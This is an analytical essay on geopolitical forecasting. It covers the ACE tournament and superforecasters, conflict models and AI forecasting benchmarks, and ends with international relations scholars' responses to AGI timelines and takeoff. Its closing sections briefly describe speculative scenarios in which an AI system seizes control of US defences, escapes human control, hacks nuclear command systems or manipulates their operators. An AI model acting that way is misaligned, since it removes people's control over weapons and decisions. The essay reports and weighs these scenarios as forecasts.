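From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Five university-based teams competed to submit the most accurate daily probabilities on political and economic questions, according to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). Each team recruited its own forecasters and chose how to combine their answers. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Tetlock had found in an earlier study that the average expert's forecasts were slightly less accurate than simple extrapolation.

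The project's questions included whether Serbia would officially become a candidate for EU membership by 31 December 2011 and whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed. The project averaged their Brier scores over days as well as questions, which rewarded people who were right early.

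The project also ran experiments inside the contest. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, whom the project randomly assigned to one of three kinds of training (none, scenario or probability) and one of four ways of working. Some worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, some joined teams of up to 25, and some traded in a prediction market. If volunteers had chosen for themselves, the keener forecasters might have picked the training, and better forecasts that came from their keenness would have been credited to the training.

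Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests. They were mostly American (76%) and male (83%), and the project paid them $150 for the first year regardless of performance. They were not a sample of IR scholars, so the results show what people can learn to do but are only indirect evidence of how well IR scholars would forecast.

Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught people to start from a reference class, such as how often leaders in similar trouble lose office within a few months, and to average estimates when they had several. Scenario training taught them to imagine more futures without letting the probabilities add up to more than 1, the mistake Tetlock's foxes had made about the break-up of Canada. Scenario training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. This gives some support to the use of scenarios,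 which Bernstein, Lebow, Stein and Weber recommended to IR scholars, but only when the scenarios have probabilities attached.

### Training, teams and superforecasters

After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, sixty people it called superforecasters, into five teams of twelve. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues report scores on a scale from 0 to 2, so the table halves their figures to put them on a scale from 0 to 1.

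| Forecasters in the second year | Question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, 45 minutes of training reduced the error of people working alone by about 8%, a very good result for so little instruction. Working in a team reduced it by about 18%, and trained teams did 28% better than untrained individuals. The evidence for training is weaker than the evidence for teams, since in the second year the benefit of training was statistically clear only in the middle weeks. But some of the "untrained" group had taken the scenario course a year earlier, which would have narrowed the gap.

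In a question's first week, the superforecasters scored slightly better than untrained individuals did in its last week, when much more was known. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so these raw averages could overstate the skill of anyone who picked easy ones, but superforecasters also scored much better when Mellers and colleagues compared people on the same questions.

With more than two thousand entrants, some were bound to do well by luck, but lucky forecasters should have fallen back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the superforecasters did not, two years in a row. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, also found that individual skill was surprisingly consistent,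 and that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted it.

The project promoted all sixty superforecasters to elite teams, so it had no equally good forecasters in ordinary teams to compare them with. Some of their success must have come from having eleven excellent colleagues, but this can hardly explain all of it. In the middle weeks, joining an ordinary team improved the Brier score by 0.035, while the superforecasters were 0.100 ahead of untrained individuals.

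The project's entry in the contest was a single combined probability for each question, not anyone's individual forecast. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, reconstructs a combination of this kind from all four years of data. It keeps the most recent 72% of forecasts on a question and gives more weight to people who have been accurate and who update often. It then pushes the weighted average $p$ away from 50%:

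$$\hat{p} = \frac{p^{1.5}}{p^{1.5} + (1-p)^{1.5}}$$

An average of 70% becomes 78%, and an average of 50% stays the same. The adjustment moves averages away from 50% because forecasters often hold different pieces of evidence. If five forecasters each know a different fact that points towards a coup, each will sensibly say something like 70%, but someone who knew all five facts would be much more confident.

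Martin tested this on 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people. When one moment was picked at random from a question that resolved "yes" and another from a question that resolved "no", the combined forecast was higher for the "yes" question 98.5% of the time. This figure overstates how far in advance the crowd could predict outcomes, because many of those moments came shortly before a question closed. Martin had expected more elaborate statistical models to beat the weighted average, but they didn't.

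### Did amateurs beat intelligence analysts?

Martin also writes that the Good Judgment Project was more accurate than professional analysts with access to classified information. People often repeat this claim, but Martin did not test it, and one of his two sources for it is Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' services. Ward wrote in 2016 that combined forecasts from trained volunteers beat subject-matter experts by about 50%, but noted that a systematic comparison was still under way.

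In 2010 the agencies opened a prediction market for their analysts on their classified network, which Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) describe in detail in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. People in such a market trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a given date. A price of 60 cents can be read as a 60% chance of a test. The agencies' market used points instead of money and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. According to Samotin and colleagues, it was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports but less accurate than ACE's forecasts.

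In the last comparison, the two groups differed both in their information and in how their forecasts were combined. ACE's volunteers had no classified information, which should have hurt them, but an algorithm weighted their probabilities and pushed them toward 0 or 100 percent. The analysts' views affected the market price only through trades made for points. The volunteers' advantage may therefore come partly from the algorithm. A fairer test would run the same algorithm on probabilities that analysts stated directly. The comparison with written reports is also difficult, because someone first has to decide what number an analyst meant by "likely".

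It seems safe to say that a large group of trained volunteers can match or beat professionals on questions of this kind without secret information, if their forecasts are pooled well. The evidence that an individual superforecaster forecasts better than an individual analyst is much weaker.

### From three months to twenty-five years

The questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. They had clear answers, and for many of them forecasters could start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. The questions that IR theorists care about most, such as whether China's rise will lead to war, have none of these advantages. Old long-range forecasts are also hard to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has looked into them, notes that many were too imprecise to judge, and that even a precise one may depend on figures that nobody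 reliably collects any more.

That makes the forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and scored in 2022 unusually valuable. Specialists did better than other participants on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Tetlock and colleagues also found that accuracy faded faster with time on borders than on nuclear questions. Brier scores worsened by about 0.005 for each extra year on borders and 0.002 on nuclear questions. Between a five-year and a 25-year forecast, this adds up to 0.10 on borders and 0.04 on nuclear questions.

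Part of the difficulty was arithmetic. If a country has a 10% chance of going nuclear in each five-year period, its chance of doing so within 25 years is $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$. Forecasters who began at 10% or more mostly raised their estimates too little as the period lengthened. The nuclear specialists made this adjustment most accurately, so they were better at the arithmetic as well as at judging the countries. Averaging forecasts helped most at 25 years, presumably because more of the disagreement over that period was random error.

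The authors concede that a sceptic could say they had asked easy questions in a placid period of history. They also recommend a different scoring rule for catastrophes. Under the Brier score, someone who gave a 1% chance to a nuclear war that then happened gets 0.98, and someone who gave 10% gets a similar 0.81. A logarithmic score, $-\ln p$, gives them 4.6 and 2.3, so the 1% forecast does twice as badly. This matters for forecasts that are still open, such as one from 1997 in which specialists and non-specialists alike put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within a century at about 40%.

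Paul Poast, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, wrote a reply at Tetlock's invitation, *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*. He was encouraged that forecasters had classified over 90% of cases correctly, but most of the events never happened, so a forecaster could score high by always saying no. Non-specialists showed almost no skill beyond that on the nuclear questions, where 94.3% of their forecasts were on the correct side of 50%, compared with 93.8% for always saying no. Specialists showed some skill, with 96.2% compared with 92.0% for always saying no on the questions they answered.

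Poast has a plausible explanation for the difference between the two subjects. Nuclear programmes are technical, so a well-informed newspaper reader will misunderstand them and tend to overestimate how easily a country can build a bomb, while border disputes are easier for an outsider to follow. The false alarms fit this explanation: when non-specialists put the chance of a border change above 50%, they were wrong 27% of the time, close to the specialists' 24%, but on nuclear weapons they were wrong about twice as often as the specialists.

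Poast's main objection is that these may be the wrong predictions to test. He argues that a good theory makes conditional predictions, "yes if this, no if that". He cites Mearsheimer's 1990 claim about Europe, which assumed that NATO would dissolve. Poast thinks the forecast "was actually quite accurate" because NATO expanded instead. But NATO's expansion left the claim untested, which doesn't show that it was accurate.

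Tournaments can score conditional claims. A few ACE questions had two possible conditions and two possible outcomes, and the project could score the answers for whichever condition occurred. So Poast's point is a good reason for IR scholars to write different questions, but not to avoid being scored.

### Statistical models of armed conflict

Another kind of forecasting developed within political science. Conflict modellers use past data to estimate how factors such as poverty, recent violence or unrest in neighbouring countries relate to the outbreak of fighting, then use those estimates to forecast the coming months. Ward's team at Duke built part of one such system, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), for the American defence and intelligence agencies. Each of its component models represents one theme from the research literature, such as the economy, the political system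 or a country's neighbours. The system combines the models, giving more weight to those that performed well on data set aside for this purpose. Ward found that the combination was generally more accurate than any single model, much as a crowd's combined forecast is more accurate than those of most of its members.

Ward reports the precision and recall of a model's forecasts six months ahead in 167 countries. Precision is the share of the model's alarms that were right, and recall is the share of actual events for which it raised an alarm. For rebellions, precision was 84% and recall was 88%. For domestic political crises, precision was 68% and recall was 49%. At those rates, the model would miss 51 of every 100 such crises and raise about 23 false alarms.

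These are good results, but Ward's figures do not separate the start of a rebellion from its continuation. Rebellions often last for years, so a model can get most of them right by predicting that countries now fighting will still be fighting in six months. Governments most want warning of new conflicts in peaceful countries, which are much harder to forecast because there are so few cases to learn from.

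The best-known public system is ViEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, which Håvard Hegre leads at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Every month it publishes forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, both for whole countries and for small grid squares across Africa and the Middle East. The forecasts are dated, so anyone can check them later.

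Tournament researchers and modellers have also worked together. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Ward, describes a later IARPA competition with 1,085 users and 398 questions. The team's system showed people the output of statistical models and then combined human and machine forecasts. It was more accurate than a version that relied on people alone, and skilled forecasters who saw the machine's predictions did better than those who saw only historical data. Simple models that extended a trend tended to beat complicated ones designed for a particular topic. That is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes better theory will quickly produce better forecasts, though the simple models covered only the roughly 45% of questions with a clear series of past figures.

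### AI systems as geopolitical forecasters

AI systems now forecast almost as well as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly matches a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI "bots". The table gives the bots' scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026). A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

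| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter, 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter, 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter, 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter, 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). When Wilson ranked everyone separately, human professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Choosing the right bots also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

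A second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, produced a similar result. It scores AI systems on questions generated automatically from data such as share prices or counts of violent events, and on questions taken from prediction platforms. The platform questions tend to concern one-off events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. Cassi's system had also overtaken the superforecasters on the one-off events, where human judgement ought to help most.

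The comparison is weakest on the human side because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would have done on the questions of 2026. The company Good Judgment objected to this in *Not So Fast* and added that it had not found AI equal to superforecasters in its client work. It has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. It also cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, which the two results from 2026 no longer support.

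These results concern the near future. According to Metaculus, the 297 questions in the spring round were due to resolve within about five months. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but he lists conditional forecasts, the kind Poast thinks good theory should produce, among the things still to be tested. The new systems already make scoring much cheaper. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. An IR scholar can now test whether a theory adds anything by comparing its forecasts with a machine's, which is one of the baselines Andrew Miller suggested for registered predictions.

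### Uptake in journals and teaching

The main reports on the ACE tournament came out in psychology journals, including *Psychological Science*, *Perspectives on Psychological Science* and *Judgment and Decision Making*. An IR scholar who read only IR journals could easily have missed them. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues 2014), also written for psychologists, presented the contest as a way to improve the quality of debate.

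Some of the work reached leading political science journals. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues used the tournament data in *International Studies Quarterly* to show that rounding forecasts into the verbal categories intelligence analysts use makes them less accurate. A year later Michael Horowitz and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Politics* that teams forecast better than individuals, and that more cooperative teams did better. Friedman and Horowitz are both scholars of international security. Conflict modelling has gone further, and the *Journal of Peace Research* published the article that introduced ViEWS in 2019. All three journals are among the twelve in the count by Fomin and colleagues, which stops in 2014, before these articles appeared.

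The two articles based on the tournament study forecasting but make no forecasts themselves. By the time reviewers saw them, every question had closed and every score was known. Their publication shows that the discipline's journals will accept research on how to predict if it looks like any other empirical study. A reviewer who admired both articles could still reject a manuscript that gave a 30% chance of war by 2030.

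*International Studies Quarterly* published a long-range forecast in 2013, in which Hegre, Håvard Nygård and colleagues predicted that the share of countries with internal armed conflict would fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050. They had tested their statistical model on past data, which gave reviewers something to check. So far the trend has gone the other way, and in 2024 Uppsala's researchers counted more state-based conflicts than in any other year since 1946. Tetlock's 25-year forecasts, which relied on people's judgement, appeared in *Futures & Foresight Science*, a specialist journal outside IR. There is only one example of each kind here, but they fit the earlier suggestion that reviewers find a model easier to trust than a scholar's opinion.

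Tetlock thanks Robert Jervis, Alexander George and Ernst Haas, three of the most respected scholars in IR, for advice and connections early in his long-range forecasting work. But he also promised the participants anonymity because they worried about professional embarrassment. Foundations outside the discipline funded the scoring of the forecasts in 2022. Tetlock and his colleagues say the resulting article might never have been written without the "prodding and support" of Luke Muehlhauser.

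Gleditsch made the case for prediction in his presidential address to the International Studies Association. He praised Samuel Huntington for making an explicit prediction in advance, though he thinks Huntington's "clash of civilizations" was wrong. Huntington had written in 1993 that if civilisation was what counted, violence between Ukrainians and Russians should be unlikely. Gleditsch also noted that researchers increasingly test their models on new data and register their studies beforehand. The association is clearly not hostile to forecasting, since it elected a conflict forecaster as its president, but presidents also use these addresses to tell colleagues what they are neglecting.

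There is less evidence on teaching. The tournament's 45-minute course would fit into any methods seminar, but nobody seems to have counted how many IR programmes use it or anything similar. In July 2026 Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published forecasts from experts, Metaculus users and three AI systems side by side. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) includes the AI systems' reasoning and tracks which questions have since resolved. This is a good model for IR, but it comes from scholars of domestic politics.

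*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score more than 55,000 written explanations from the ACE data for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as using past frequencies or claiming that something was inevitable. The scores predicted forecasters' accuracy with a correlation of 0.51, and were better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. Reviewers who received forecasts could therefore learn something about a forecaster's likely accuracy from the explanations, even without a track record.

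Human readers' ratings of the explanations correlated at 0.40 with forecasters' accuracy, compared with 0.50 for the language model on the same sample. The readers gave too much credit for length, which was almost unrelated to a forecast's accuracy. They were tournament participants or staff, not journal reviewers, but reviewers who judge a forecast by how thoroughly its author argues for it might well make the same mistake.

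### Use in government

Intelligence agencies paid for the research and had the most to gain from it, yet they hardly used the results. One official told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the classified prediction market. Nobody they spoke to knew of any attempt to include ACE's forecasts in a report. No agency wanted to take over the market permanently, and its funding ran out in 2020.

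To find out why, they interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence and who knew about the platforms. Fifteen cited bureaucratic politics, fourteen cited decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and twelve cited ignorance of how accurate the platforms were. Only two said the platforms were hard to use, and only two said the methods were opaque. These counts are approximate because the researchers derived them from answers to a question about how to make new initiatives last, and put an answer in a category if any one researcher thought it fitted.

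The officials' explanations resemble ones heard in universities. One thought that middle managers would fear the platforms because numbers "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Another described the market as disruptive because it counted everyone's view equally, whatever their rank. An analyst who had ignored the market said he had assumed that its users were bored people "who did not have an actual job". Intelligence analysts make claims about the future for a living, so they can't be averse to forecasting itself. They disliked being scored, and many IR scholars may dislike it too.

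One official argued that most important decisions would be the same whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That must sometimes be true, but it depends on the costs. If evacuating an embassy would cost $30 million and prevent a loss of $100 million, it is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is 40% but not when it is 20%. Another official made a complaint that is harder to answer, that the platforms concentrated on "asking things that can be measured" at the expense of what policymakers wanted to know. Several officials also wanted the reasons behind a number, which neither platform summarised systematically.

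Most of those who complained about lack of interest thought one powerful supporter could fix it, for example by asking to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing. Sixty per cent of all interviewees favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. The researchers found their interviewees largely through earlier forecasting projects, so other officials might be less enthusiastic.

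Governments still use forecasting programmes. Martin lists two that now run continuously: the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which advises the US government, and the British government's Cosmic Bazaar. Civil servants, diplomats, intelligence professionals and academics make forecasts on the British platform. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports that one of the platform's main purposes is long-range forecasting of events that the current crisis has pushed down the agenda. Participants post their forecasts anonymously, as forecasters did for Tetlock in 1997.

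## How international relations scholars have responded to AI timelines and takeoff arguments

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*, that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that the free world's survival was at stake. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings for 2030, astonishing prosperity and human extinction. IR journals have hardly ever published forecasts that world politics will change abruptly around a specific date. Several IR and security scholars have replied, mostly in commissioned papers and online essays, and they have treated the dates in very different ways.

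### Arguments that set the date aside

Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that as a scholar of international security he is "not equipped to speak with confidence" about how likely AGI is to arrive soon. He instead asks how AGI would affect war if it came, in an essay written for Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre.

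Weisiger expects AGI to help an army less than one might think, because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. If a general chooses between two equally good routes of attack by tossing a coin, even a perfectly intelligent defender who can cover only one route will be in the wrong place half the time. Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The plan relied on deception, but it was also a huge gamble, because the Allies could have cut off the attackers if they had understood it sooner. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but could not have eliminated this risk.

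Weisiger also doubts that speed would be decisive. In Ukraine, each advance in drones has led to jamming, netting and other defences, and an army that fights with AGI would have to keep replacing the equipment it lost. Political limits would also remain, since the United States had enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not impose the governments it preferred. He concludes that the first country to deploy AGI would gain a modest advantage, so wars to stop a rival from deploying it first should be unlikely if leaders share his view.

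Erin Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, also gives no date. She classes AGI with information technologies such as networked computers and automation, which states have controlled only loosely or not at all. States have agreed to much stricter rules for technologies that do physical damage directly, such as chemical weapons and nuclear fission. "Why would AGI be an exception?" she asks. Her answer depends heavily on which technologies she compares AGI with. People who expect a fast takeoff think AGI would be an exception because it could improve itself.

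The political scientist James Fearon makes the most detailed conditional argument in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume of five papers that Perry World House and the research organisation RAND commissioned. He responds to the claim that AGI could undo the nuclear revolution, by which he means that a state with a few well-hidden nuclear weapons can deter invasion by a much stronger one. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it. Fearon says his arguments "do not depend critically on how soon" AGI or superintelligence arrives.

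A country with AGI could escape that threat only with a near-perfect missile defence or a first strike that destroyed every weapon. Fearon points out that such a strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of working, all would work only about 37% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and an attacker can build in backups. But nobody could test the whole attack beforehand, so even an AGI could not give a leader reliable odds. If missile defences improved greatly, the weaker state could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

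### The dates that scholars gave

The other four papers in the volume all give estimates of when AGI might arrive. The table shows how widely these estimates differ and how much each paper's argument depends on its estimate.

| Paper | When AGI might arrive | Does the argument depend on the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage | By the end of 2027, for work done on a computer | Yes, because little time remains to agree on safety standards |
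| Vaynman and Volpe | In five to ten years | Not strongly, by their own account |
| Mueller | Not before the 2030s | Little, because leaders' beliefs matter more |
| Kreps | In 15 to 30 years | Yes, because a long wait is the danger she describes |
| Fearon | No date | Not critically, by his own account |

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quick and fairly open race might therefore be safer than a slow and secret one. By her dates, the dangerous period could last until the 2050s. If Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, is right, it will end in a year or so, and the danger will be that companies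 and governments cut corners on safety to reach AGI first.

Differences in definition do not explain the gap between Kreps's and Brundage's forecasts. Kreps's definition requires a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across several fields. Brundage's requires computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. That seems at least as demanding, yet Brundage expects it more than a decade sooner.

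Apart from Fearon, the IR scholars in the volume named dates, but none attached a probability. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that AGI "could emerge" within their window, without saying whether they think this is likely. Brundage makes an outright prediction, on the condition that nobody makes a serious effort to stop what he predicts, and that prediction can soon be scored.

The volume is weak evidence about the discipline as a whole. The editors asked for papers on a race to AGI, so a scholar who thought the subject absurd would probably have declined. One of the editors, Michael Horowitz, had earlier used the forecasting tournament's data in his research. The funders of RAND's AGI initiative include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long worried about advanced AI, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

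### Lindsay's case against the timelines

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and security at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He compares talk of AGI to prophecies of the end times, and suspects that much of it is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech intended to persuade without regard for the truth.

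Lindsay fairly complains that definitions of AGI vary widely. His own estimate is for a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. This is a very high bar, since a system that beat people in every area but one would not meet it. At the end of 2027, Brundage could be right about computer work and Lindsay could be right about AGI as he defines it. Lindsay's estimate is therefore not a direct rebuttal of most of the forecasts he attacks.

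Lindsay also finds contradictions in what people say about AGI. His main example is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt and others, which describes AI both as a key determinant of order and as a destabilising force. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so Lindsay argues that AGI stories can justify any conclusion. But the two descriptions are compatible, because a technology can upset one order and shape the next, as gunpowder did. Even a muddled book about the effects of AGI would not be evidence about when AGI will arrive.

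Lindsay's argument about incentives is better. AI companies need enormous investment, and he cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $3 trillion for American data centres alone by 2029. They may also gain from safety rules that burden smaller competitors, while defence contractors gain from fear of a Chinese victory. IR scholars call the general process securitization, which means presenting an issue as a security threat so that people accept exceptional measures.

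These incentives are a good reason to discount what the companies say, but they are not evidence that it is false. Suppose someone thinks AGI by 2030 has a 20% chance, and believes AI executives would be 90% likely to promise it whether or not it was coming. By Bayes' rule, hearing the promise should leave the estimate at 20%. People who expect powerful AI also have different incentives. Lindsay himself quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone and wants a worldwide, indefinite ban on large new training runs, which would not obviously serve the companies' commercial interests.

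Lindsay says that extrapolations such as *AI 2027* look scientific but contain "dubious assumptions about relationships and models". He does not identify these assumptions. If he is right, the forecast deserves less confidence, but AI could progress faster or slower than it predicts.

Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, had objected to Aschenbrenner in much more detail. He argued that language models could not reason, that good training data might run out by about 2028, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. As evidence that models were not learning to reason, he cited tests including a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model had scored 43% and people averaged 84%. These objections were specific enough for later results to count against them, and some have. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of reasoning across many subjects,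 the highest score known to one military writer in early 2026 was 44.4%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Kannegieter had allowed for such progress by writing that none of the obstacles was inherently unsolvable.

Lindsay's deepest objection is that machines lack judgment. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's 1979 remark that the trouble with artificial intelligence is "that computers don't give a damn". Military decision-making is often described as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors observe, automated weapons act and AI can fill in missing data, but Lindsay thinks the goals and values guiding the cycle still come from people, as much as they did in the Bronze Age.

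Only this part of the essay could justify a number close to zero, since a permanent obstacle would rule out AGI in 2041 as firmly as in 2027. Yet Lindsay accepts that machines beat people at chess and Go, and a chess program doesn't care whether it wins. He would have to show that some cognitive tasks can't be done well without caring about the result, and he admits that a short essay can't fully address such questions. The argument is much stronger as a claim about command. However capable machines are, governments may keep people in charge of decisions about war so that someone is accountable. That would limit AGI's effect on war without delaying AGI.

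Lindsay is clearly willing to talk about the future. His "approximately zero" by 2041 is a bold long-range forecast. If it means 1%, his expected Brier score is better than that of someone who says 20% only if the true chance is below 10.5%, the midpoint. He also forecasts, more loosely, that a crash in AI investment "may not be far away" and could endanger global security more than any intelligence explosion.

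### Writers who accept an early date

In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, Ben Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human abilities within a decade and argues that military leaders need a new philosophy of war to deal with it. His article opens with a scenario in which OpenAI announces a preliminary AGI in late 2026 and China follows in 2027. In the scenario, the American system takes control of US defences on 27 May 2030, and the two countries' systems then destroy each other within hours, along with almost all modern technology.

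The story's precise dates make it vivid but improbable. It includes an American breakthrough in 2026, a Chinese one in 2027, an American system taking over defence in 2030 and a war between the machines. If each had a 50% chance given the earlier events, the chance of all four would be about 6%. Tetlock's experts similarly overestimated the probability of detailed stories about Canada. Zweibelson presents his story as an illustration rather than a forecast, and he gives no probability for his actual forecast of "the next decade or less".

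He divides opinion about AI into three tribes and calls the sceptics "boomers", who are "in denial of where AI is headed". He gives some space to their arguments, including the possibility that developers will run out of useful training data. But treating doubt as membership of a tribe is no better than Lindsay's treating belief as a religion, because neither label helps a reader decide when AGI will arrive.

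Some people who have made national security policy also expect AGI fairly soon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that opened on 30 April 2026. Respondents ranged from former under secretaries to retired admirals and generals. According to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent guessed that AGI would arrive by 2032 and was 90% confident that it would arrive by 2040. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero. Different definitions of AGI could explain part of this gap, but hardly all of it.

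The survey shows that officials, who work in a profession close to IR scholarship, will give dates and probabilities when asked, though it does not show that their forecasts are right. A third of respondents also expected AI to escape human control irrecoverably within ten years.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, opened its own survey on the same day and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that the survey asked about 2035. But it asked about "frontier" AI, meaning whatever is most advanced at the time, so respondents did not have to decide how capable that AI would be. More than 80% expected the rules governing AI to be more fragmented than coherent. A 54% majority expected the ability to build frontier systems to spread to many countries and groups, while 46% expected two or three actors to keep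 it to themselves.

The experts surveyed were willing to describe the future, but they answered with sliders that ran from one extreme to the other, which makes their forecasts hard to check. A rating of 30 for coherence is an estimate of how coherent the rules will be, not a probability, and two people could disagree in 2035 about whether it had come true. Respondents reported low confidence in their answers, and only 28% of those who named their field worked in IR or security studies.

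### Takeoff and the claim of a break with the past

A forecast of AGI by 2032 could be right even if nothing dramatic followed. Takeoff arguments add that AI would then improve itself so quickly that past patterns would no longer be a guide. Someone can accept an early date and reject a fast takeoff, or expect AGI in 2060 followed by a very fast takeoff, so evidence about timelines is only indirect evidence about takeoff, and vice versa.

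Zweibelson accepts the argument for a fast takeoff. He imagines a system that writes a doctoral dissertation in a month, then 1,000 copies of it doing the same, and eventually a million dissertations an hour, with the new knowledge used to improve the AI. Going from 1,000 a month to a million an hour is a 730,000-fold increase in output, which Zweibelson attributes to improvements that the systems would find in themselves. People disagree about whether they could find enough of them. He also treats each dissertation as a discovery, although many dissertations require experiments that take time. Lindsay describes the same loop more briefly and calls the removal of humans from it "a big if!"

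For IR, the speed of takeoff matters mainly because it determines how much advantage a small lead gives. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another. If every advance takes a year, the second country stays half an advance behind. Now suppose the first advance takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, as in the simplest argument for a fast takeoff. After two years the leader has completed the whole series, and the follower has completed only two advances. In reality something would slow the leader down, but even a more limited acceleration could turn a short lead into a decisive one.

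This possibility underlies a widely discussed argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. As Delaney summarises it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expect that if a rival is about to build superintelligence, great powers will fear for their survival and attack the rival's data centres first, with cyberattacks or even bombs.

Vaynman and Volpe avoid the problem by assuming that the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time. Among other reasons, they cite how quickly the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up with Western models despite export controls. But the assumption excludes the case in which a lead of a few months matters most. It is a forecast about takeoff, although they present it as a premise. If it is wrong, their proposed cartel of leading states and companies would be harder to form, since a country with a decisive lead would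 have less reason to join.

Fearon replies to takeoff arguments more directly, comparing them to Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. If AGI could hack a nuclear command system, he answers, the defender could disconnect the system from outside networks. If AGI could then brainwash the system's operators, he doesn't know what anyone could do, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world. He argues that people can hardly have a useful discussion about policy if they may credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow. The only rational course would then be to try to destroy all work on AGI immediately.

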